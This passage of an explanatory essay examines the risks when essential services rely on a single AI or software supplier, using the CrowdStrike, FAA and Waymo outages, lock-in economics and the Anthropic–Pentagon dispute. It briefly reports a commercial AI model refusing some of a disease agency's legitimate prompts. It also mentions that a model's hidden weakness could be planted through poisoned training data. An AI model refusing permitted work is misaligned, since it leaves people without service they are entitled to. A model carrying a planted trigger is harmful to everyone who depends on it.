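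Real infrastructure is less fragile than the model. A hospital with a generator doesn't close the moment the grid fails, and some of the same researchers later found that weaker dependence between the networks makes the collapse gradual again. But if an AI ran a power grid from a data centre powered by that grid, each would still depend on the other, as in the model. A large blackout could shut down the AI just when the operators needed it to restore supply, unless the data centre's own generators kept running.

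### One update and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that many large organisations install on all their computers. Attackers keep changing their methods, so the company sends small updates automatically. According to CrowdStrike (2024), the company published an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to collect data on new attack techniques. Windows computers that received it crashed. Those that were offline until after 05:27 were not affected, and neither were Mac and Linux machines.

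According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the software on each computer expected 20 input fields, but the update contained 21. This mismatch caused the software to read memory it should not have accessed, which crashed the computer. The company's validation checks had missed the fault, and earlier content for the same feature had worked normally.

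About 8.5 million computers crashed in 78 minutes, and many could not restart properly. Microsoft estimated that they made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. No crash caused another. A check-in desk in one country and a hospital ward in another, connected only by a shared supplier, could go down within minutes of each other.

Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights as a result and did not return to normal until 25 July, while other airlines recovered quickly from the same fault. The shared software explains why the airlines failed at the same time, but how long each disruption lasted depended heavily on the airline's own systems and staff.

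The copies of CrowdStrike's software all failed at once because the company sent the update to all of them within minutes, not simply because they were the same product. Sending updates that quickly is also how CrowdStrike protects them from a new attack. If it had sent the update to 1% of them first and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed. A company that supplies one AI model to many utilities would also have to choose between updating them all at once and starting with a few every time it released a new version.

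### One router and a nation's flights

On Friday 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. The officials and companies involved have blamed routers, wiring and each other, but none has blamed an AI. The case is relevant because a fault at one or two small sites spread through a national network despite its backups.

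The FAA's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) describes about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Modern equipment could easily handle that load, but it destabilised the FAA's old equipment and disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of its 22 main control centres. Investigators found excess traffic at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing a router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

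Accounts of the trigger differ in ways that affect who gets the blame. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. On 13 November they forced the installation through on a flawed fibre-optic line, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent switch of a circuit from copper to fibre. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it.

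Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy sided with the router's maker. He told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and monitored the network inadequately, so a loop of data kept circulating. He also conceded that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) adds that Duffy's department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, which disputes part of his account and says it will cooperate.

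In all these accounts, the failure cascaded. Controllers had trouble on both their primary and backup lines, so having two lines gave less protection than it appeared to. To guard against a common-mode failure, the FAA also turned off the broadcast function on about 60 similar routers, any of which might have started another flood.

L3Harris says it had made similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. That is probably true, but it is very weak evidence about the risk of a rare shared failure. There had also been a smaller warning in 2009, when an outage delayed 820 flights. Hanson notes that the department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, one of the companies that later formed L3Harris.

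The network kept a minimum service going. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although the FAA says the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. The FAA halted departures everywhere, including in the areas of the five centres that it did not list as affected. This was sensible because a plane that takes off from an unaffected region may have to land in an affected one, but it extended the disruption to the whole country.

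### One driver in every Waymo

Waymo, a robotaxi company, uses the same driving software across its fleet. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and others had to swerve around them.

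Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a human before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo then told the fleet to pull over and paused the service.

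Such a backlog can grow quickly, because staffing that is ample for separate problems can be far too small when one problem reaches every car at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. Ten staff can handle 300 requests an hour, three times the usual 100. If a blackout makes each car ask once an hour, requests rise to 1,000 an hour and the backlog grows by 700 an hour. A car that joins the queue after one hour has to wait two hours and twenty minutes.

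The backlog also delayed the people trying to clear the streets. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a city hearing, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge of requests, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. A common-mode failure in the cars' behaviour therefore started a cascade through their support staff.

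The number of stalled cars is uncertain. Local News Matters reported that the blackout left more than 1,500 inoperable. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo declined to give state regulators a figure in January and said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a small number of cases. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the failure was in operational management, not the cars' software. That fits the backlog, but the software and the support staff were both parts of the system Waymo ran.

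Sharing one system made the problem quicker to fix. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to ask for help (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). No city could retrain all its human drivers that fast, but if the new instruction were wrong, every car would follow it.

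On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. It had also paused them nationwide after similar incidents in May, made changes and started bringing the rides back in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

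A service that depends on one AI can stop everywhere for two reasons. The fault may be everywhere, or the operator may find a fault in one place and have no safe way to keep running elsewhere. When three Waymo cars in California ignored a road closure, their mistake was evidence about every car running the same software, so a national pause made sense even though no one was hurt. The same mistake by three human drivers would not be a reason to suspend every driver in Phoenix. Waymo could still run more than half a million rides a week on city streets because the fault seemed to affect only freeways. A water utility that lost confidence in its only dosing system would have no such option.

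Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, a reduction by a factor of between five and six. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautioned Sataua that the software keeps changing, so results from older miles may not describe the current version. The figures also count crashes, which mostly involve one Waymo at a time. They can't be compared with the factor of nine in the ten-region example, because that factor concerns how often everything stops at once.

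### Attackers and hidden faults

The arithmetic so far has treated failures as accidents, but an attacker can choose when to cause one. If ten regions run identical software, a flaw that lets an attacker into one region's system will probably let them into the others. They could wait, then disrupt all ten during a heatwave, when the regions have the least spare capacity. Attacks of this kind would have a shared-cause fraction close to 100%, even if ordinary breakdowns almost never coincided.

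A trained model may also have faults that nobody knows about. With conventional software, engineers can eventually trace a failure to a specific error in the code or data. An AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and no one can yet interpret them reliably enough to predict what the model will do in every situation. A model might dose water correctly for years, then dose it wrongly during a severe drought that ends in a flood, because its training included few such cases. Every copy would have the same weakness. Someone could also plant a weakness deliberately by tampering with the training data.

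A hidden fault shared by every copy of a system can cause one outage or many, depending on what triggers it. If the trigger is a local event such as a burst main, the copies will fail on different days, and engineers may be able to fix the others after the first failure. If it is a drought, a heatwave or a particular date, they may all fail together. Essential services are vulnerable to simultaneous failures because weather, holidays and power cuts often affect many sites at once.

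Typologies of AI risk usually sort such cases by cause. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds structural risks to the categories of accident and misuse. A structural risk comes from the way AI changes the environment and incentives around it, even if nobody makes a mistake or means harm. CrowdStrike's update was an accident, and the same crashes would have been misuse if a hacker had caused them. The structural problem was that so many airlines, banks and hospitals had come to rely on one product, which can happen with or without AI.

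The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly, as large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A small, specialised model that ran every water utility in Europe might fall outside that definition, even though the risk of simultaneous failure depends partly on how many places use a model. The Act does have separate rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure.

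Structural risk is hard to reduce because each buyer may be choosing sensibly. Suppose nine of the ten regions share a system and the tenth is deciding whether to join. If harm grows with the square of the number of regions down, joining raises the expected harm per day by about 0.18. Half of that increase falls on the other nine regions, which lose a neighbour that could have helped them. The tenth region has little reason to count their share of the harm when it compares prices.

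### The argument over software monoculture

Security experts debated this risk in the early 2000s, when nearly all desktop computers ran Microsoft Windows. In 2003, *CyberInsecurity*, a paper by Dan Geer and six colleagues, warned that these computers shared the same flaws, so one piece of malicious code could spread among them worldwide. It suggested that no operating system should run more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. The paper's publisher was a trade association that included Microsoft's competitors, and Geer soon lost his job at a security firm that had Microsoft as a client.

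Others replied that one system is easier to patch and defend. Engineers can concentrate on its flaws, and staff need to learn only one set of settings. An organisation with four systems has to keep up with the flaws in all four and will probably know each less well. If the systems are connected, an attacker can enter through the weakest.

Whether several systems are safer than one depends largely on what the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one system. If everyone uses the same system, the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking in somewhere and the same chance of shutting down everything. With three different systems and independent chances, the attacker gets into at least one 27% of the time but into all three only 0.1% of the time. Three systems are therefore worse for protecting customer records that an intruder could reach through any of them, but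 much better for preventing a national blackout. This assumes the three systems have different flaws, and different AI models often make the same mistakes.

AI has probably weakened this protection by making flaws easier to find. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Trust, but prepare* that AI can find flaws faster than people can investigate and patch them. They also report that in November 2026 Google identified, for the first time, attackers whose AI found weaknesses and launched attacks with no human involved.

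In 2003, an attacker facing ten different systems needed skilled people to study each of them, which could cost nearly ten times as much as studying one. If AI makes each extra system cheap to study, variety by itself will deter few attackers. In the example with three systems, suppose AI raises the chance of breaking into each from 10% to 50%. The chance of shutting down all three then rises from 0.1% to 12.5%. Variety still helps, since a single shared system would face a 50% chance, but it now cuts the risk by a factor of four instead of a hundred.

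Defenders can use the same AI tools to find flaws first, which helps a shared system most because one repair protects everybody. But repairs can also cause outages. VandeHei and Allen cite a report that banking executives and US intelligence officials told lawmakers that rushed patches for flaws discovered by AI had contributed to some of the US outages in mid-November 2026. CrowdStrike's update was also a defensive measure.

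When someone discovers a flaw, the operator of a shared system must therefore choose between patching every region immediately, which could break them all, and testing the patch for a week, which would leave them all exposed. Ten separate operators would do more work in total, but a bad patch would usually affect only one of them. AI may well speed up testing, which would make this choice easier.

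### Plurality as a source of resilience

Some thinkers extend the case against monoculture from software to whole societies. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-age spruce, which were easy to count, manage and sell. The first crop did very well, partly because it grew in rich soil left by the old forest. Later plantings suffered from poorer soil, storms and pests, and some second-generation stands produced 20% to 30% less wood. Because a tree takes about 80 years to mature, the foresters had a long record of success before the problem became obvious.

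The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued for polycentric governance, in which many authorities deal with overlapping problems. Some will do badly, but the others can keep working, compare results and copy what succeeds. If all of a country's regions use the same dosing policy, the country has nothing to compare it with and may take much longer to notice that the policy is poor. Having several authorities or companies also means that a person turned down by one, for example for a job or a loan, may be able to try another.

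Ostrom's early studies of American police forces found that small and medium-sized departments generally did at least as well as large ones at patrolling and answering calls, but that crime laboratories and training academies worked better at a larger scale. Essential services might similarly share research and forecasts while keeping control of equipment, such as valves, separate.

Separate systems have drawbacks too. A small town may lack the money to run its own system properly, and its residents may have more outages than they would under a national one. Ten regions that each fail on 10% of days are worse off than ten that share a system failing on 1%, even under the squared measure of harm, which averages 1.9 per day for the separate systems and 1 for the shared one. The case for separate systems is strongest when they are all reasonably good.

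It also requires that they actually be separate. Ten regions could hire ten contractors that all depend on the same cloud company, security product or AI model. The airlines that cancelled flights in July 2024 were competitors with their own planes, crews and managers, but their computers crashed on the same morning.

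## What power does the supplier gain, and why is it hard to leave?

A shared supplier can cause trouble by accident, as CrowdStrike did, but it can also exploit its position deliberately. A water utility that has handed its whole service to one AI can't simply leave when the price rises, because it has to keep supplying water while it changes systems. This gives the supplier bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

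### How a utility becomes locked in

In the first year, the supplier's engineers connect the AI to the utility's sensors, pumps and billing records. They store the readings in the supplier's format and label each valve by the supplier's scheme. A rival would have to translate all of this before its own system could control anything.

The contract might also make leaving harder by running for ten years, charging a fee for ending early, and leaving unclear who owns the record of the AI's past decisions. A rival would find that record valuable because it shows how the network behaves in droughts and on bank holidays. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models, so the utility would have to check with its lawyers whether it could train a replacement on the record.

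The staff learn how to phrase requests to the AI system and which of its warnings they can ignore. The people who understood the old pump scheduling program retire, and the utility has no reason to replace them.

Of the things that make a supplier hard to leave, procedures built around one model's behaviour are the hardest to see. Suppose the utility sends out a crew whenever the AI puts the chance of a burst main above 80%. These alerts are right nine times in ten, and managers hire crews on that basis. A rival's AI might find leaks just as well but assign probabilities differently, so that its 80% alerts are right only six times in ten. Four trips in ten would then be wasted instead of one, until someone worked out a new threshold. A large utility could have hundreds of rules like this, and probably nobody wrote down which of them depend on the model.

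### How much extra the supplier can charge

Suppose that switching to a rival costs the customer S once and then saves it x a year. At a discount rate of r, saving x every year forever is worth x/r today. Switching pays only if x/r is greater than S, so the current supplier can charge up to rS a year more than the rival without losing the customer. If S is £200 million and r is 5%, that is £10 million a year.

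AI is changing too quickly to assume that the saving from switching will last forever. If the utility expects the rival's offer to stay better for only ten years, the saving has to exceed £25.9 million a year to justify leaving. If it expects five years, the figure is £46.2 million. Rapid progress in AI can therefore strengthen lock-in, although it also produces rivals good enough to justify switching.

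A rival can offer to pay some of the cost of switching, because the customer would then be locked in to the rival. For the same reason, suppliers may compete hard for the first contract and offer a large discount, so the customer may not overpay over the whole life of the system. But the managers who get the early discount have often left by the time the price goes up, and a utility that spent the discount on lower bills can't get it back.

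The cost of replacing the AI tends to grow as it takes on more work. Suppose moving each job to a new supplier costs £5 million, and testing each pair of jobs that exchange data costs another £1 million. If all the jobs exchange data, an AI with four jobs has six pairs and costs £26 million to replace. An AI with twelve jobs has 66 pairs and costs £126 million to replace, which is nearly five times as much for three times as many jobs.

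AI could also make leaving cheaper. Coding agents can translate data formats, rewrite connections and replay old decisions to find where a new model behaves differently. Suppose £120 million of the £200 million is software work, and the rest goes on retraining staff, legal work and running both systems side by side. If AI cut the software cost by 80%, S would fall to £104 million and the most the supplier could overcharge would fall to £5.2 million a year. The utility would still want to watch the new system through a dry summer and a hard frost.

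Customers may stay with a supplier even when its reputation is badly damaged. Fujitsu built Horizon, the accounting system behind the wrongful convictions of hundreds of Post Office branch managers. Patterson (2026), in *Letter from the Director of Fujitsu relating to government contract extensions*, told MPs that the company had voluntarily declined to bid for 49 government tenders. Public bodies still kept extending their existing contracts with Fujitsu.

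### Raising the price

When the chip company Broadcom bought the software company VMware in 2023, it changed how it charged for programs that many large organisations use to run their servers. AT&T sued, and according to an email filed in the case in 2024, Broadcom had proposed a price increase of 1,050% in one year. The companies later settled. An increase that large can exceed rS and give even a locked-in customer a reason to leave, so a supplier that knows its customer well will usually ask for less.

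A supplier can also charge its customers more for using somebody else's product. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was concerned that Microsoft made it more expensive to run Microsoft software on rival clouds than on its own. The CMA also found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider in a year, though this is weak evidence by itself that leaving is hard, since satisfied customers don't switch either. Microsoft replied that the CMA's provisional findings did not reflect how the market works and relied on "hypothetical scenarios", as Computing reported. The CMA has since begun a broader investigation into whether Microsoft has "strategic market status" in business software, according to its *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026).

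### Retiring or changing a model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had built their habits around the older model, and after they complained, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Businesses that connect their own software to a model usually get more notice. OpenAI gave them three months before it switched off GPT-4.5 in July 2025, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for its public models.

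Sixty days would be very little time for a utility whose AI doses drinking water. A new model is a bigger change than a typical software update. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, engineers cannot update a Claude model like conventional software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one before approving it for use. When a supplier retires a model, even customers who stay with that supplier have to pay the part of S that covers testing and new thresholds.

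A supplier's general rules can also get in the way of a public body's work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The court found no sign of malice or negligence, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Unlike a disease agency, a control room dealing with a burst water main might not be able to wait for such a fix.

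### Cutting off access

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and disabled both models for all customers the same day to be sure of complying. It understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, but considered the method narrow and no more dangerous than what other public models could do. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and the company restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

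Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days, so probably very few customers depended on it for anything vital. A utility that had relied on it for years would have had one evening to move to another model. A utility outside the United States would be in a worse position. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI users. Such checks might let an American utility keep most of its staff connected, but they would do little for a utility in Lyon.

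A narrower case began in February 2025, when the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (PBS's *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Microsoft (2025) replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. It said it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but did not say who disconnected Khan.

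Both accounts agree that one official lost access, not the whole court. Lawfare calls the episode an ambiguous precedent, which seems right. It is good evidence that sanctions can reach a public official through a software supplier, but not that Washington can cut off a foreign institution's access at will. The court still took the risk seriously. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative.

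Microsoft promised in April 2025 to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, as Fortune reported. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, later told British MPs that the company also offers a version of its cloud that can do some kinds of work while disconnected for a time. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, objected that the US government has more leverage over Microsoft than anyone else does. Milward answered that a company that willingly cut off its customers "would not have a business for very long", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Concern for its reputation gives Microsoft a strong reason not to cut people off by choice, but that reason matters much less when continuing the service would break the law. A lawsuit also takes months, and essential services such as water supply can't stop while the case is decided.

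Operators can lose access to an AI system even if no one decides to cut them off. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, expects some AI suppliers to fail or merge. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), he advises operators to ask what their contracts guarantee if a supplier goes bankrupt, and whether they could still run their plants manually.

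### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address.

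The Pentagon's practical complaint was about who would settle doubtful cases. A senior official told Axios that the two categories had a large grey area and that negotiating each use with a supplier was unworkable (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). A utility could face the same difficulty on a smaller scale if its supplier's terms banned "high-risk automated decisions", because someone would have to decide whether that included shutting off a street's water.

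On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work, or might instead declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. As the court later noted, the two threats are hard to reconcile as claims about Claude's safety. They make sense, though, if the Pentagon resented its supplier but still needed the product.

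Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months. In March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic tools used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, missing its target by more than a month because so many systems contained it (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026, citing the BBC).

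The Pentagon, one of the world's most powerful customers, needed about seven months to stop using Claude. Claude mostly helped people there with research and intelligence analysis and did not run a service from end to end. A utility run by a single AI would have more to replace and fewer engineers. Still, the Pentagon did leave, and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said that users preferred some of the new models. Michael was a party to the dispute and had good reason to say this. His admission that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model" is more persuasive because it went against his interest. The Pentagon's general AI portal now offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

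Anthropic had much less technical control than the Pentagon first alleged. Michael's memorandum warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that it could not. Once the Pentagon had a copy of a model, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down, and could enforce its limits on use only through the contract. Fable 5's customers lacked this protection because they reached the model through platforms that Anthropic controlled. A utility that holds its own copy of a model avoids sudden retirements and remote shutdowns, but it still needs the supplier for newer models.

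The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold access or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. This describes lock-in correctly. It is a good reason to buy from several suppliers, but a much weaker reason to forbid defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as Hegseth also tried to do.

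Courts have split on whether the government acted legally. In August 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, 17 former officials from both parties asked the appeals court to reconsider the case (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

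### When the government commands the system

A government could avoid dependence on a supplier by owning the AI outright. Whoever commands the system would then have a great deal of power over everyone it serves. Suppose a minister wants a benefits office to stop paying people in a town that voted for the opposition. With human staff, many people have to carry out the order, and any of them can refuse, delay or call a journalist. If it takes 20 officials and each has a 10% chance of refusing or leaking, there is only a 12% chance that none of them does. If two administrators can instruct an AI to do it, and each has the same 10% chance of refusing or leaking, that rises to 81%.

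These figures assume that officials decide independently, but frightened people often don't. Many bureaucracies have carried out terrible orders. Still, rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and putting one AI system in charge of administration would reduce the number they need.

An AI could refuse unlawful orders itself, but whoever trained it would have decided which orders it refuses. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of "veto power". A supplier's veto can protect people. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services it provided to Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence that supported parts of a Guardian report (Microsoft, 2025). It said it wanted to ensure its services were not used for mass surveillance of civilians. No outside company could have done this if the ministry had owned all its systems.

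A company's terms of service are nonetheless a poor substitute for law. Voters cannot remove the company's managers, and future managers may care more about keeping the contract. If a government takes over the system to escape a supplier's veto, the public benefits only if someone can still overrule the minister. The government ought to replace the veto with a better check, such as requiring a court order or a second official's approval before mass changes to payments or supplies.

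### Rules on concentration and switching

| Rule | Who it covers | Does it reach AI models? | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers, payment firms and their technology suppliers | Yes, when a financial firm buys one as a digital service | In application since January 2025; first list of 19 critical providers in November 2025 |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers to finance that the Treasury designates | It can, if the Treasury designates the supplier | Rules in force since January 2025; no designations by January 2026 |
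| EU Data Act | Cloud and similar services in any sector | Probably, when customers use one as a cloud service | In application since September 2025; general ban on switching charges from 12 January 2027 |

DORA requires financial firms to consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and to have an exit plan for services that support important functions. EU authorities also supervise the suppliers they consider critical. The 19 companies on their first list include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses an AI model through one of those clouds therefore has a supervised supplier between it and the model's developer. Supervisors can inspect critical suppliers and fine them for refusing to cooperate, but their recommendations are not binding on the suppliers. As a last resort, national authorities can make a bank stop using a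 critical supplier.

Under the British regime, regulators can set resilience standards for a supplier and investigate it directly, but only once the Treasury has designated it. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

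The Data Act would matter more to a water utility because it is not limited to finance. It lets customers of cloud services leave with at most two months' notice. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Customers can take the data they put in and the data their use generated, but not the supplier's trade secrets. The utility would leave with its sensor readings and probably its decision records, but without the model that made the decisions.

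The Act's ban on switching charges does not apply to services built mostly for one customer and not sold widely. An AI fitted to a single utility's pumps, valves and refund rules might well qualify for this exemption, and the supplier could then go on charging the utility to switch. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the switching rules further for custom-made services under older contracts.

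These rules can reduce S and force some customers to plan their exit. They would not have kept Fable 5 available in June 2026, because Anthropic was obeying a government order. A European utility in that position would have had a right to its data and could have given two months' notice, but it would have needed another way to run the pumps that evening.

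## Can people take over when the AI stops or errs?

The oldest alternative is for the utility's own staff to run the pumps by hand. Plans for AI in essential services often assume that staff could do this in an emergency. That depends on how years of automation have affected their skills, their numbers and the manual equipment.

### The ironies of automation

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants and similar industrial processes. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the hard tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The better the automation, the less practice its operators get, and the more unusual the problem is likely to be when they have to step in.

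Operators lose their skill at controlling a process by hand if they don't use it. For example, if water takes 40 minutes to travel from the chlorine dosing point to the sensor, an operator who raises the dose will see no change for 40 minutes. An operator with recent practice waits, but one without it may raise the dose again, overshoot, cut it too far, and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from the corrections.

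Knowledge of how a plant behaves also fades, and Bainbridge doubted that people could learn it in a classroom without practice. The early automated plants benefited from supervisors who had once run them manually, which later supervisors would never have done.

People also struggle to monitor a machine for long. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the machine, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Asking operators to log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and uses more data than a person, the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether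 the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training. That spending is hard to justify to a finance director when nobody has had to take over for ten years.

### Four steps against the clock

To take over from an AI, people have to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide what to do and then do it.

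| Step | Time | Information | Staff | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Seconds if the AI stops; possibly days if it makes a quiet mistake | Readings that do not pass through the AI | Someone on duty | Independent sensors and alarms |
| Understand | Often half an hour or more | The state of the network and the AI's recent actions | Someone who knows how the plant normally behaves | Displays that work without the AI |
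| Decide | Minutes to hours | Which customers cannot lose supply | Someone with the authority to choose | Phones or radios |
| Act | Minutes from a control room; hours if crews have to travel | Current maps and valve positions | Enough crews for every site | Hand wheels, local switches and vehicles |

The half-hour for understanding is a rough guess based on Bainbridge's account of manually controlled plants, where operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency starts without that preparation.

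People must notice the failure, work out what is happening, decide what to do and do it in less time than the service can last with nobody in charge. Suppose a utility's AI stops at 2 a.m., when the reservoirs hold enough water for six hours. An alarm sounds within five minutes, the operator spends 30 minutes working out the state of the network and 15 minutes deciding, and crews need two hours to reach the pumps and start them. The pumps start with more than three hours of water left, so customers notice nothing.

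Now suppose the AI keeps running but misreads a sensor, so it lets the reservoirs drain while its screens show them as full. If the first warning is a customer's phone call five hours later, the same crews will start the pumps nearly two hours after the water has run out.

Mistakes are more dangerous than stoppages in that people may not notice them. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Research on doctors suggests that people are poor at catching an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In one trial, the AI's errors misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

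### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, and researchers have tested how well they fly without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off various aids. Only two ever practised with all the aids off, yet most could still hold a course, height and speed by hand.

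They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

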